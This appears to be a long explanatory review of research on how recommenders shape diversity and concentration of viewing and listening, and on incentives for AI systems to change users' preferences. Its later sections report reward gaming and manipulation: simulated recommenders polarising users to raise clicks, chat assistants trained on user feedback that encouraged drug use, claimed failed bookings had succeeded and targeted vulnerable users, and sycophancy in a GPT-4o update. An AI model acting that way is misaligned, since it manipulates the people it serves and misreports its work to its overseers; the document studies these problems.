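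To see which titles gained, the researchers ranked the catalogue by number of plays. They called the top 5% of titles superstars, the next 45% the middle tail and the bottom half the long tail. The improvements shifted recommendations and plays from the superstars to the middle tail and hardly affected the long tail.

| | Improving system compared with the frozen one |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations (HHI) | −5.7% |
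| Concentration of plays (HHI) | −1.2% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played per person | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

The concentration of plays fell only about a fifth as much as the concentration of recommendations. People can still search for a hit, return to a series they have started, or ignore the home page. Still, the shift in plays shows that people wanted at least some of the added variety.

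Aridor and colleagues explain the middle tail's gains with a model in which the system recommends a superstar whenever it can't tell what a person would like best. Suppose a superstar is the best choice for 50% of people, a middle-tail title for 40% and a long-tail title for 10%. An older system finds the right title for 60% of the middle-tail group and 20% of the long-tail group, and shows everyone else a superstar. Superstars then get 74% of recommendations, the middle tail 24% and the long tail 2%. If a better system raises both success rates by ten percentage points, superstars fall to 69%, while the middle tail rises to 28% and the long tail to 3%. The middle tail gains more than the long tail because its titles are the best choice for more people.

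This account is plausible, but Aridor and colleagues assume that the middle tail gains most rather than deriving it from their model. Their reason is that Netflix already matches superstars well and has too little data on the long tail. A new service that still had trouble matching its hits with viewers might show a different pattern.

The HHI of plays is almost exactly the chance that two plays picked at random are of the same title. With millions of viewers, those two plays will nearly always come from different people, so a 1.2% fall in the HHI means that viewers became very slightly less alike by this measure, which gives heavy viewers more weight. The Jaccard overlap could still have risen, because it ignores how often people play each title.

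It is less clear whether people liked the average title more. They finished or watched a substantial part of 1.3% more titles and gave 0.57% more positive thumbs. But the share of plays that lasted at least 30 minutes fell slightly (allowing for shorter titles), as did the share that got a positive thumb. One reason may be that the improved system led people to start extra titles that interested them less than their usual choices. When Aridor and colleagues tried to correct for this, they couldn't tell whether the newly chosen titles suited people better or worse.

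All of the researchers worked at Netflix during the project. Their sample is very large, and the random assignment provides strong evidence that the improvements caused the differences. But they compared a very good recommender with a slightly better one. They did not test the effect of having no recommendations or measure tastes.

### Replacing the recommender in a model

An experiment that took recommendations away from millions of people would be expensive for Netflix. Zielnicki and colleagues instead used their model of viewing to estimate both engagement and how concentrated viewing would be under three replacement systems.

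| Replacement for the current system | Change in HHI | Change in Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | +37.5% | +1.1% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Titles picked at random | −2.5% | −0.7% |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) mainly reflects the biggest hits, while the thousands of titles that few people watch strongly affect the Gini coefficient. A popularity list can therefore raise the HHI by 42.5% and leave the Gini coefficient almost unchanged. A researcher who used only the Gini coefficient would have concluded that the choice of recommender hardly affects concentration.

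Random recommendations are the closest option here to a neutral baseline, because they promote every title equally. The current system makes viewing only about 3% more concentrated than random recommendations do, and about 30% less concentrated than a popularity list does. Whether the recommender concentrates or disperses viewing therefore depends on what it replaces, as in Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation of shoppers.

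The model takes people's viewing histories as given, so it can't be used to estimate what they would want to watch if the lists had been random all along. The small difference from random recommendations therefore doesn't establish that most of the concentration on Netflix comes from people's own preferences.

The table is also approximate for two other reasons. The researchers used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorization, so the comparison may make the current system look better than it is. They also assumed that recommendations would influence viewers as much as they do now even if the system picked titles at random, though viewers would probably soon learn to ignore random recommendations.

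In both the model and the 60-day experiment, better targeting helped moderately popular titles most. The two results aren't fully independent, because the research teams overlap and both used Netflix data from early 2025. The experiment is still a useful check on the model, because it didn't rely on the model's assumptions about how people choose.

### What changes when people join a streaming service

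Before streaming, trying an unfamiliar album usually meant buying it. In *Changing Their Tune*, Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg (2018) studied what happened when that cost disappeared, using individual listening histories that covered many digital music platforms. They found that people who took up streaming played far more music, and a greater variety of it, in the first months. The effects weakened later, but after half a year these listeners were still playing substantially more music, and more diverse music, than they otherwise would have. They also discovered more new music and played their best discoveries more often.

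Listeners can become more alike even as each one hears a greater variety of music. Knox and Datta, marketing researchers at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, studied whether this happens by comparing pairs of listeners around the time they joined Spotify. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) reports that joining made listeners' music more similar overall. The study divides this effect into two parts, one that increased similarity and one that reduced it.

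Two people's listening can overlap more simply because each of them listens to more artists, even if nobody steers them towards the same music. Suppose there are 2,000 artists, and Maya and Jonas each listen to 100 of them at random. On average they will have 5 in common, a Jaccard overlap of 0.026. If each listens to 200 at random instead, they will have 20 in common on average, and the overlap roughly doubles to 0.053.

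The second part is whatever remains after allowing for this. If Maya and Jonas share only 15 artists, their overlap is 0.039. They are more alike than before, but less alike than two people each choosing 200 artists at random would be. The Tilburg study found this pattern. Once it adjusted for the larger number of things people played, joining Spotify made listeners less similar. Both effects grew over time and were stronger for heavy users.

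The unadjusted overlap matters for whether Maya and Jonas will have music to talk about, and it went up. The adjusted figure, which went down, is more relevant to whether Spotify steers people towards the same music.

The main result changed between 2017 and 2020. *The Impact of Music Streaming on the Similarity of Listening Behavior* (Datta, 2017), a summary of a talk, reported strong evidence that Spotify makes listening less similar. The effect appeared in both artists and genres and lasted at least five months. The 2020 paper opens with the opposite finding. The two results would agree if the 2017 figures had already been adjusted for people listening to more music, but the summary doesn't describe such an adjustment.

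*Platform-Guided Consumption Similarity* (Knox and Datta, 2023), a later version of the work, examines whether Spotify makes people's listening more alike by drawing them to the artists it promotes. MSI's short research summary, *Does Music Streaming Favor the Mainstream?*, concludes that streaming algorithms appear to make people's listening more alike and favour promoted artists, but that platforms also expand listening and leave total diversity largely unchanged.

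None of this isolates the recommender's effect, because someone who joins Spotify gets a vast catalogue, the chance to try new music at no extra charge, editors' playlists and personalized recommendations all at once. People also choose when to join. If Jonas subscribes because a new friend got him interested in jazz, his listening would probably have broadened anyway. The Tilburg researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes among people who join with changes among people who don't. This accounts for trends that affect everybody, such as a worldwide hit, but not for the influence of a friend Jonas makes in the month he subscribes.

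Way, Garcia-Gathright and Cramer, in *Local Trends in Global Music Streaming*, used five and a half years of Spotify's streaming data and found that listeners' preference for music from their own country rose between 2014 and 2019. A shared language and geographical closeness also came to matter more for which foreign music people played. This counts against the idea that streaming inevitably gives every country the same songs. But the study tracked listening over time and did not test the effect of recommendations. Spotify's audience in each country also changed during those years, and the newer subscribers may have preferred local music from the start.

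### When the catalogue responds

The Spotify and Netflix experiments lasted between one week and two months, which is too short for musicians and film-makers to change what they produce in response. Over several years they might, which could add to or reverse the recommender's effect on listeners.

Suppose listeners play folk 10 million times a year, and a folk song needs 500,000 plays to cover its costs, so there is room for 20 new songs. A better recommender finds more people who like folk, and plays rise to 12 million. If the number of songs stayed at 20, each would get 600,000 plays. But record companies see the profit and release more, until there are 24 songs with 500,000 plays each. A short experiment would show the rise in plays per song but end before the extra songs came out and brought that number back down.

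The recommender could also reduce the supply of other music. If it moved plays away from a style whose songs were barely covering their costs, some new songs in that style would never be released. Listeners would then have less of it to choose from, and in the following year's log they would seem to have lost interest in it.

Economists call this endogenous entry, which means that the number of products on the market depends on what producers expect to earn. Schnidman (2024) builds it into a structural model of the music streaming industry, in which listeners, a recommender and the companies that own the rights to recordings all affect one another. The model is meant to estimate what would happen under conditions nobody has observed, including market changes that a randomized experiment on listeners couldn't produce. Like the Netflix model, it is only as good as its assumptions about behaviour,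 and it needs them for record companies as well as listeners.

There is some evidence that producers have already moved towards medium-budget films. Aridor and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Benner and Waldfogel, which found that digital distribution has helped sustain production of these films. This fits the gains for moderately popular titles on Netflix, but cheaper cameras and the services' need for exclusive titles could also have encouraged such films. Holtz and colleagues point out that if personalization divides audiences into smaller groups, producers may do better with many cheap niche programmes than with a few expensive ones. The fragmentation in their experiment could then grow as producers adapted to it.

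### Which results really conflict

Most of the apparent contradictions between these studies disappear once we account for their different measures and comparisons. The studies find that personalization narrows people's listening but streaming broadens it, and that Spotify makes people both more and less alike.

| Study | Comparison | Within-person diversity | Similarity between people | Concentration |
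|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues | Personal podcast picks with a popularity list, randomized | Lower, by category | Lower | Lower |
| Anderson and colleagues, observations | Programmed with organic listening | Lower | Not measured | Not measured |
| Anderson and colleagues, experiment | Songs ranked by similarity with songs ranked by popularity, randomized | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
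| Aridor and colleagues, Netflix | Improving with frozen recommender, randomized | More titles per person | Slightly lower, going by the HHI | Lower |
| Zielnicki and colleagues | Current recommender with simulated replacements | Not measured | Not measured | Much lower than with a popularity list, slightly higher than with random titles |
| Datta and colleagues | Streaming with earlier listening | Higher | Not measured | Not measured |
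| *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* | After joining Spotify with before | People play more different music | Higher, but lower after adjustment | Not measured |
| Way and colleagues | Countries on Spotify, 2014 to 2019 | Not measured | More local listening | Not measured |

The findings on within-person diversity from Holtz and colleagues and from Datta and colleagues are compatible, although they seem to conflict. A person's listening can broaden when she moves from buying albums to streaming, and still be narrower with personalized recommendations than it would be with a list of popular podcasts. The Netflix result is consistent with both findings, because people can play more titles without playing more kinds of title.

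A randomized experiment on product sales by Lee and Hosanagar (2019) seems to contradict the results of Holtz and colleagues, who discuss it at length. Introducing a recommender left individual diversity unchanged or raised it, and made total sales more concentrated. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the difference may come partly from measurement, since they looked at categories and Lee and Hosanagar looked at products. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own Gini coefficient covers individual podcasts and it fell too.

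The experiments' different baselines are a better explanation for the gap between their results. Lee and Hosanagar compared having a recommender with having none, while Spotify's comparison group already had a list of hits. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, a recommender likewise concentrated sales compared with no recommendations and dispersed them compared with a bestseller list, so the two experiments could both be right. The experiments also used different algorithms in different markets, so the baseline may not account for all of the gap.

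The disagreement about whether Spotify steers people towards the same artists is more serious, because it arises within a single line of research. In the 2020 version, people have less music in common than their wider listening would predict, which suggests that Spotify isn't steering them together. In the later summary, algorithms favour promoted artists and make people's listening more alike. Both could be true if Spotify steers everyone towards a few promoted artists but otherwise steers them towards different music. Measuring the two effects together would then hide the first.

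Spotify could test this by randomly withholding its promoted playlists from some new subscribers for a year while keeping their personalized recommendations unchanged. Researchers would sample the same number of plays from each person and measure overlap separately for promoted artists and for all other artists.

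## When a system gains by changing what people like

A recommender can raise engagement by better predicting what people already like or, if its recommendations can change tastes, by shifting those tastes towards things that are easier to predict or supply. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike regard the second method as a form of cheating in many cases, including news recommendation, because the algorithm changes the task instead of solving it.

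### Drift without an incentive

Suppose Maya's app recommends bossa nova because she is likely to play it tonight, and after a year she likes it more. Her taste has drifted, as in the models of repeated exposure, but the app would have made the same recommendations if her taste could not change. Now suppose another app spends a month recommending music she mostly skips, because listeners who go through such a month end up with a taste that the catalogue can satisfy every night. This app gives up plays now to get more later, and it would gain nothing by doing so if her taste were fixed.

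In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) say that a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This definition doesn't require the system to understand or intend anything. A system has an incentive to change tastes whenever doing so raises its score.

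An incentive can also exist without affecting what a system does. If training counts only the next click, the system gets no credit for later clicks that result from changing a user's taste. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden. A different training method can reveal it, but the system may still lack the data or capacity to act on it.

### Four premises

The argument that recommenders will learn to change tastes has four premises:

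1. Recommendations affect what people later enjoy.
2. Some tastes produce more engagement than others.
3. Training rewards the system for later engagement.
4. Training can find recommendations that lead people to those tastes.

If all four are true, and the later gain exceeds the engagement lost along the way, the highest-scoring strategy includes changing people's tastes.

Direct evidence is weakest for the claim that recommendations affect later enjoyment. In Spotify's podcast experiment, for example, the differences between the groups shrank soon after the recommendations stopped. Even when an intervention has lasting effects, a change in taste may not be the cause.

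*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a large short-video platform's campaign to discourage late-night use. The platform promoted videos of celebrities telling people to go to bed, and ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users. During the campaign week, late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Engagement stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

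Luo and colleagues explain this as discovery. The recommender had been showing some users so little celebrity content that it lacked the data to predict that they would like it. The campaign supplied that data, and the system then recommended more celebrity content. If this is right, a feedback loop raised engagement for weeks without changing anyone's taste. But the experiment measured behaviour, not enjoyment, so some users may also have grown fonder of celebrity videos.

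Some tastes probably produce more engagement than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a service may have more content for some preferences, and that a strong preference for one kind of content may produce more engagement than a neutral one. For example, a music service can offer a fan of current pop something new every day, but it might run out of new songs for a fado enthusiast.

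Only some recommenders are rewarded in training for later engagement. Recommenders have traditionally been myopic, meaning they are designed to satisfy people's current desires. Carroll and colleagues describe a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement, citing work led by YouTube and Meta. This is usually done with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time.

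Some systems fall in between. Netflix chooses its engagement signals with long-term subscriptions in mind, but this doesn't by itself train a recommender to account for later effects. If training credits each recommendation only with the play it produces that night, a month of unwelcome music would still score badly, even if it changed the listener's taste and led to more plays later.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

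Reinforcement learning usually relies on a model called a Markov decision process, in which a single reward function scores every action. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduce a version in which the reward function can change, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Each action can alter both the situation and the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Her state of mind determines how she scores the next action. Leaving out the situation, the total reward is

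total = R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + … + R(θₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁)

where θ is her state of mind at each step, a is the system's action and h is the horizon, the number of steps that count. According to the 2024 paper, recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement implicitly maximise this total, because every click comes from the person as she is at that moment.

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking such content and scores the first showing at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further showing at +100.

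| Steps of conspiracy content | Total as Bob scores each step at the time | Total by Bob's original standards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 |

Over three or more steps, the system's best strategy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It must keep showing him conspiracy content, because he returns to his original state of mind as soon as it stops. All the gains are measured by the preferences of a Bob that the system created. Using a different version's preferences causes other problems, and the paper compares eight possible objectives.

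The result depends on invented payoffs. If the changed Bob scored each showing at +10, the total after ten steps would be −10, and a system with a ten-step horizon would do better not to change him.

### Why neither long nor short horizons are safe

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible sets of preferences. A particular action is certain to move her from the first set to the second, and she can never go back. If her average reward per step after the change would be higher than the best average the system could achieve without it, then every optimal strategy over a long enough horizon changes her preferences.

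Even a tiny improvement can make changing someone's taste worthwhile for the system if it counts plays over a long enough period. Suppose the app loses 30 plays at the start by changing Maya's taste, then gains an extra half a play a week. It recovers its loss after 60 weeks. A system that maximises plays over one year should therefore leave her taste alone, while one that maximises them over two years should change it.

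But the theorem assumes that the change is permanent. If Maya's new taste wore off after 40 weeks, the app would gain only 20 plays in return for the 30 it gave up, however long its horizon. The argument is therefore weaker when tastes drift back, unless the app can maintain the new taste without giving up many more plays.

A clickbait example in the same paper shows that short horizons can do harm too. A misleading headline gets more engagement today but makes the viewer trust later recommendations less. Suppose an ordinary video earns 5 points from a trusting viewer and clickbait earns 7. Once the viewer has lost trust, an ordinary video earns 1 point and clickbait earns 2. A system that counts only the current visit shows clickbait every time and earns 25 points over ten visits, while ordinary videos would have earned 50. A system that also counts the next visit will show the ordinary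 video today, because that can earn 12 points over the two visits, while clickbait today can earn at most 9.

A shorter horizon rules out strategies that take too many steps or bring gains too late, but it also hides delayed harms. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

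### Early simulations of the incentive

Krueger and colleagues showed that a system trained to maximize only its immediate reward can still end up acting to increase later rewards. In one test, a learner played repeatedly against its own previous move. If it cooperated, it lost half a point immediately and gained a full point at the next step. A learner that counts only the current step should never cooperate, and ordinary training almost always produced one that didn't.

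The researchers then added an outer layer of selection, training many learners side by side and regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though each learner's own training still ignored the future. Those that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores at selection time, so they survived.

Next they simulated a news recommender. Showing a topic at the top of the page always increased users' interest in it, so their interests would change under any recommender. Users also came back more often if they liked the top article. With outer selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner and users' interests changed more. But compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, selection changed interests more only when accuracy was above 60%, and changed them less when accuracy was low. This suggests that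 only fairly capable recommenders benefited from changing users' interests.

The researchers also tried moving each learner to a different environment at every step, so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the game but not in the news simulation.

Companies may select recommenders in a similar way. If engineers test several for two months and keep the one with the most viewing, they could favour one that happens to make tastes easier to satisfy, even if each was trained only on the next click. This is an inference from the simulations by Krueger and colleagues, who did not study such tests.

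Kasirzadeh and Evans instead built a recommender that was meant to plan ahead. It showed each simulated user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for each click. One of the five kinds of user was strongly left-wing and began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance of clicking on centrist or right-wing posts. Showing partisan users posts from the opposing side made them more likely to click on posts from their own.

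The system was not given users' politics, so it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring them. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts for about a quarter of the session, and mostly left-wing posts for the second half. It did the reverse for right-wing users. Centrists did not polarise in this way, and the system showed them what they already liked.

To see how this could increase clicks, suppose that ten right-wing posts raised the left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 40% to 75%, the highest the simulation allowed. She would click on about one of those ten and 15 of the next 20 left-wing posts, for a total of 16. Showing her 30 left-wing posts from the start would produce 12 clicks.

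A much simpler recommender earned a similar reward. It chose posts at random for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever source had the best record. The elaborate strategy was therefore hardly necessary for a good score, but training produced it every time the researchers repeated the process. The comparison is imperfect because the random posts would also have polarised some users.

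### Predicting and penalising changes in taste

In a 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues tried to predict, before a new recommender was launched, how it would change people's tastes. They represented preferences and items as lists of numbers, as matrix factorization does. A company knows only which items it offered a person and which she chose, so the researchers assumed that people are exponentially more likely to choose items that better match their preferences.

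A neural network trained on past records estimates a person's preferences at the next step from the lists she has seen and the choices she has made. The choice rule converts this estimate into a prediction of what she will pick from the next list. Training adjusts the network to make these predictions match people's actual choices.

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers have it offer a list to a simulated copy of the person. They draw a choice from the predicted probabilities, add it to her history and estimate her preferences again. Repeating this many times gives a range of ways her tastes could change.

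Nobody can directly check such forecasts against real people's preferences, so the study used simulated users whose preferences the researchers knew. These users behave according to an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes. They move towards preferences they expect future recommendations to satisfy, but they also value what they enjoy now.

Tastes in this simulation are directions on a circle, and everyone starts near 130 degrees. The researchers made choices less random for users whose tastes are near 80 or 270 degrees, which allows a recommender to get more engagement from them. They generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and trained a network on three-quarters of them to estimate users' preferences. The network did almost as well as a method that knew exactly how the simulated tastes changed.

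A recommender trained by reinforcement learning without a penalty drove users' tastes towards one small region. A myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. Under random recommendations, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted towards the other favoured region.

Harmful changes of taste are difficult to define, so Carroll and colleagues instead chose two reference points that they considered fairly safe: the user's initial tastes, and the tastes she would have developed under random recommendations, a rough substitute for having no recommender. The penalised system scores the items people choose by their current tastes and by each reference point, and maximises the sum of the three scores. Items that people would enjoy only after their tastes had changed therefore score lower.

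| Engagement judged by | Myopic, no penalty | Reinforcement learning, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Reinforcement learning, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning without the penalty produced the most engagement, but users chose items that would have had no value to them under their initial tastes. With the penalty, they ended up with items they would have valued under all three sets of tastes.

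The penalised system was trained to maximise the sum, so its high sum is less impressive than it looks. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, though the paper calls this reduction slight. Engagement was only about 8% lower than with the unpenalised myopic recommender.

These figures rely on the simulation's true preferences, which a company would not have. When the researchers trained the reinforcement-learning systems on the network's simulated people instead, the true sums were 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The network's estimates were 7.17 and 15.15, which ranked the two systems correctly but put the unpenalised system's sum at more than twice its true value.

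The penalty can also discourage welcome changes. If Maya could learn to love fado through well-chosen recommendations but not through random ones, the penalty would count against teaching her. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their set of safe changes is incomplete and that the penalty is deliberately cautious.

### Evidence from systems in use

The evidence for deliberate steering comes mainly from simulations, in which programmers decided that tastes would move and how recommendations would move them. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose their set-up so that reinforcement learning would act on the incentive to change tastes, and that not all real settings will have this property. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. The sleep-reminder experiment is more recent and took place on a real platform,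 but it seems to show a system discovering people's existing tastes rather than changing them.

Many deployed systems also optimise over short horizons, partly because long ones are difficult to train on. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat assistants with simulated users, using horizons of up to ten steps. Longer horizons did not produce significantly more harmful behaviour than horizons of one or two steps, apparently because training became unstable, so the result might change with better training methods.

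However, the same study found plenty of harm at short horizons. Some assistants learned to encourage users' drug use or to say that a failed booking had succeeded, because the simulated users then gave better feedback. In a therapy-like set-up, the assistant targeted vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of the population and behaved normally with the rest, so an average across all users could easily hide the problem.

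Chat assistants also provide evidence from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's assistant partly on heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which people gave to about 0.1% of its messages. New users who gave more of these reactions on their first day were more likely to still be active in their second week, so the reactions seemed a reasonable proxy for long-term satisfaction.

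In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the most strongly optimised assistant received 28% more Love reactions than the original, but a separate model trained on expert judgments scored it 16% lower for helpfulness. The share of replies containing "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the assistant sometimes ended conversations unnecessarily. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a Love reaction, because people often reacted at the end of a pleasant chat.

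This supports the premise that training can raise a score in unintended ways with real people. It doesn't show that anyone's taste changed, since the assistant only had to exploit a habit people already had. Han and colleagues add that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay with a service, can be much harder to model. That makes it harder to train a system on the delayed reward that changing tastes would bring.

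Bob's case, in which a person approves of a change after it has happened, has a closer parallel in a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might distort people's beliefs, make value judgments for them or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

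In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs as a result. Approval was lower than average when users had acted on the assistant's advice in ways they often regretted, such as sending a message it had written. People may therefore give good ratings to influence they don't recognise.

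This evidence is observational and mostly concerns beliefs and decisions, not tastes. Users who wanted agreement may have both sought out risky conversations and rated them highly. Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard model of human preferences, the kind developers use to train assistants. Choosing the replies it scored highest neither substantially increased nor reduced harmful ones. So training doesn't automatically reward the replies users approve of.

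OpenAI had to withdraw an update partly because of this kind of feedback. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the version of GPT-4o released on 25 April 2025 included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes may together have made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree. OpenAI also believes the changes weakened the model's main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025).

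OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people eventually tire of, just as a longer horizon helps with clickbait. But it would not help someone like Bob, who is more satisfied after the change than before.

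## Earlier, current or later preferences: which should count

Priya mostly listens to metal and used to dislike opera. Her music app played her opera for a year anyway, and now she loves it and says she is glad it did. But Bob was also glad after a recommender turned him into a conspiracy theorist, so her gladness doesn't settle whether the app served her well.

Some facts about the year would help in judging it. If Priya disliked opera only because she thought it was all shrieking, her later opinion is better informed. If the app chose opera because the licences were cheap, she might be less glad once she knew. It would also matter whether she had asked for something new, how unpleasant the first months were, and whether she could still find metal when she wanted it. But someone who knew all this would still have to decide whether to judge the year by the taste she had before it, the taste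 she has now, or something else.

### Eight ways to score the same five years

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should count, and an example with invented numbers shows how much the results can differ. Priya originally gets 5 points from a year of metal and −5 from a year of opera. A year of opera permanently changes her taste, so that she then gets 8 points from a year of opera and 2 from a year of metal. The app must choose between five years of metal and five years of opera.

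| Whose preferences count | Metal | Opera | What the app should play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current: hers at each moment | 25 | 27 | Opera |
| Final: hers at the end | 25 | 40 | Opera |
| Initial: hers at the start | 25 | −25 | Metal |
| Natural course: those she would have had without the app | 25 | −25 | Metal, if her taste would have stayed the same |
| Constrained: current, but the app must not alter their natural course | 25 | Ruled out | Metal |
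| Short-sighted: current, counting only the next step | 5 | −5 | Metal |
| Privileged: whichever ones someone judges to be correct | Depends | Depends | Depends on the judgement |
| Unanimous: every version of her must prefer the plan to having no app | Allowed if all agree | Ruled out | Metal, if all agree |

One argument for using current preferences is that the person living through a moment seems the best judge of it. But, as with Bob, this gives the system a reason to change the person's preferences. It can even favor influence that no version of the person wants. In another of the paper's examples, someone in her usual state of mind gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Influence puts her in a second state of mind, in which she gives them 25 and 20. She would rather be left alone in both states. Yet over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50 points and influencing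 her every time earns 180, because she scores both options higher in the second state.

Adding up the points also assumes that scores from different versions of a person are comparable. Bob could protect himself by strengthening his first objection from −100 to −10,000, but the later Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Using final preferences is appealing because people often understand what they want better by the end. But earlier objections then count for nothing, so one showing of conspiracy content, instead of three, is enough to make changing Bob worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate an answer after reading all of it, so flattery can raise the rating.

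A short-sighted system is appealing because it can't plan to change anyone for the sake of later rewards. It can still do harm, for example by promoting clickbait or by continuing to show Bob conspiracy theories if he already believes them. It is also hard to tell whether a system really is short-sighted. In 2016 YouTube chose each video for the viewing time it was likely to produce over the whole session, which partly depended on what the system showed next. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers keep retraining a system like this on its own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up behaving as though it planned ahead, although their argument simplifies how real services work.

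The privileged rule works if someone can identify the right preferences, such as those Priya would have if she knew more and thought more clearly, but it is difficult to decide which ones are right. In another of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and doesn't want her AI trainer to urge her to exercise. After it urges her anyway, she has more energy and wants it to keep doing so, even when she is tired. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, but many people would favour Diana's later preferences and Bob's original ones. A rule based only on the scores has to treat the two cases alike, so it can't match both judgements.

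### How serving first preferences can trap a person

If only a person's initial preferences count, a system gets no reward for just making that person easier to please. This protects a user who starts out disliking conspiracy content. But if a user starts out as a conspiracy theorist, under this rule the system should keep him one, and should bring him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because if the system has kept them the same, it will learn the same preferences again.

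They also imagine a cooking game in which doing a task makes the player like it more, and the player at first cares only about delivering plates. A robot that serves her initial preferences would stop her from putting a single onion in a pot, since she might then want to deliver onions too, even if that would be better for both of them. A robot that serves her current preferences would instead block the plates until she learned to like onions, because the game involves three onions for every plate. Similarly, an app that served only Priya's first taste would have a reason to keep opera away from her in case she liked it.

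In a more serious case, a therapy chatbot that learned a user's preferences at the start might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that he would later have questioned. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a related problem for whole societies, in which values drift between generations and a system tied to past preferences fits people less and less well.

Serving someone's initial preferences can also require a system to change that person. For example, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his ambition should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he loses 10 points at every step as judged by his new preferences.

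Using the preferences a person would have had without the system avoids some of this lock-in, because it lets her tastes develop. It doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition if the system had left him alone. Like the penalty on changes of taste, it gives no credit for improvements that only the system could bring about. The constrained rule goes further and forbids any change to the natural course of a person's preferences. That rules out manipulation, but it would also rule out what a good music teacher does, and in most of the paper's examples the only behaviour it allows is doing nothing.

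### Giving every version a veto

Under the unanimous rule, a plan must be at least as good as having no system by the standards of every version of the person who could come about. If several plans pass, the system picks one that can't be made better for any version without making it worse for another. The rule is appealing because no version of the person would have grounds to wish that the system had never existed.

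Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but all three think that staying undecided is worst. A rule based on what they agree on therefore allows the system to encourage either career.

Often, though, one version of the person objects. The original Bob vetoes conspiracy content and the tired Diana vetoes exercise, so in both cases inaction is the only option every version accepts. The more ways a system could change someone, the more versions of that person have to agree. The original Priya would veto the opera. The app could still help her find better metal music, but only if the opera-loving Priya, who doesn't exist yet, would also prefer that to having no app.

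Inaction has drawbacks too, since Diana stays on the sofa. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no other option passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. They find no rule that works in every case, and conclude that designers must either be so cautious that they may rule out useful help, or make disputed judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing preferences.

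### Changing a taste and changing an ideal

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit writes that from the age of 7 to 24 he most wanted to be a poet, and that he wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. He thought most people would find it hard to believe that his old desire still gave him a reason to write poems.

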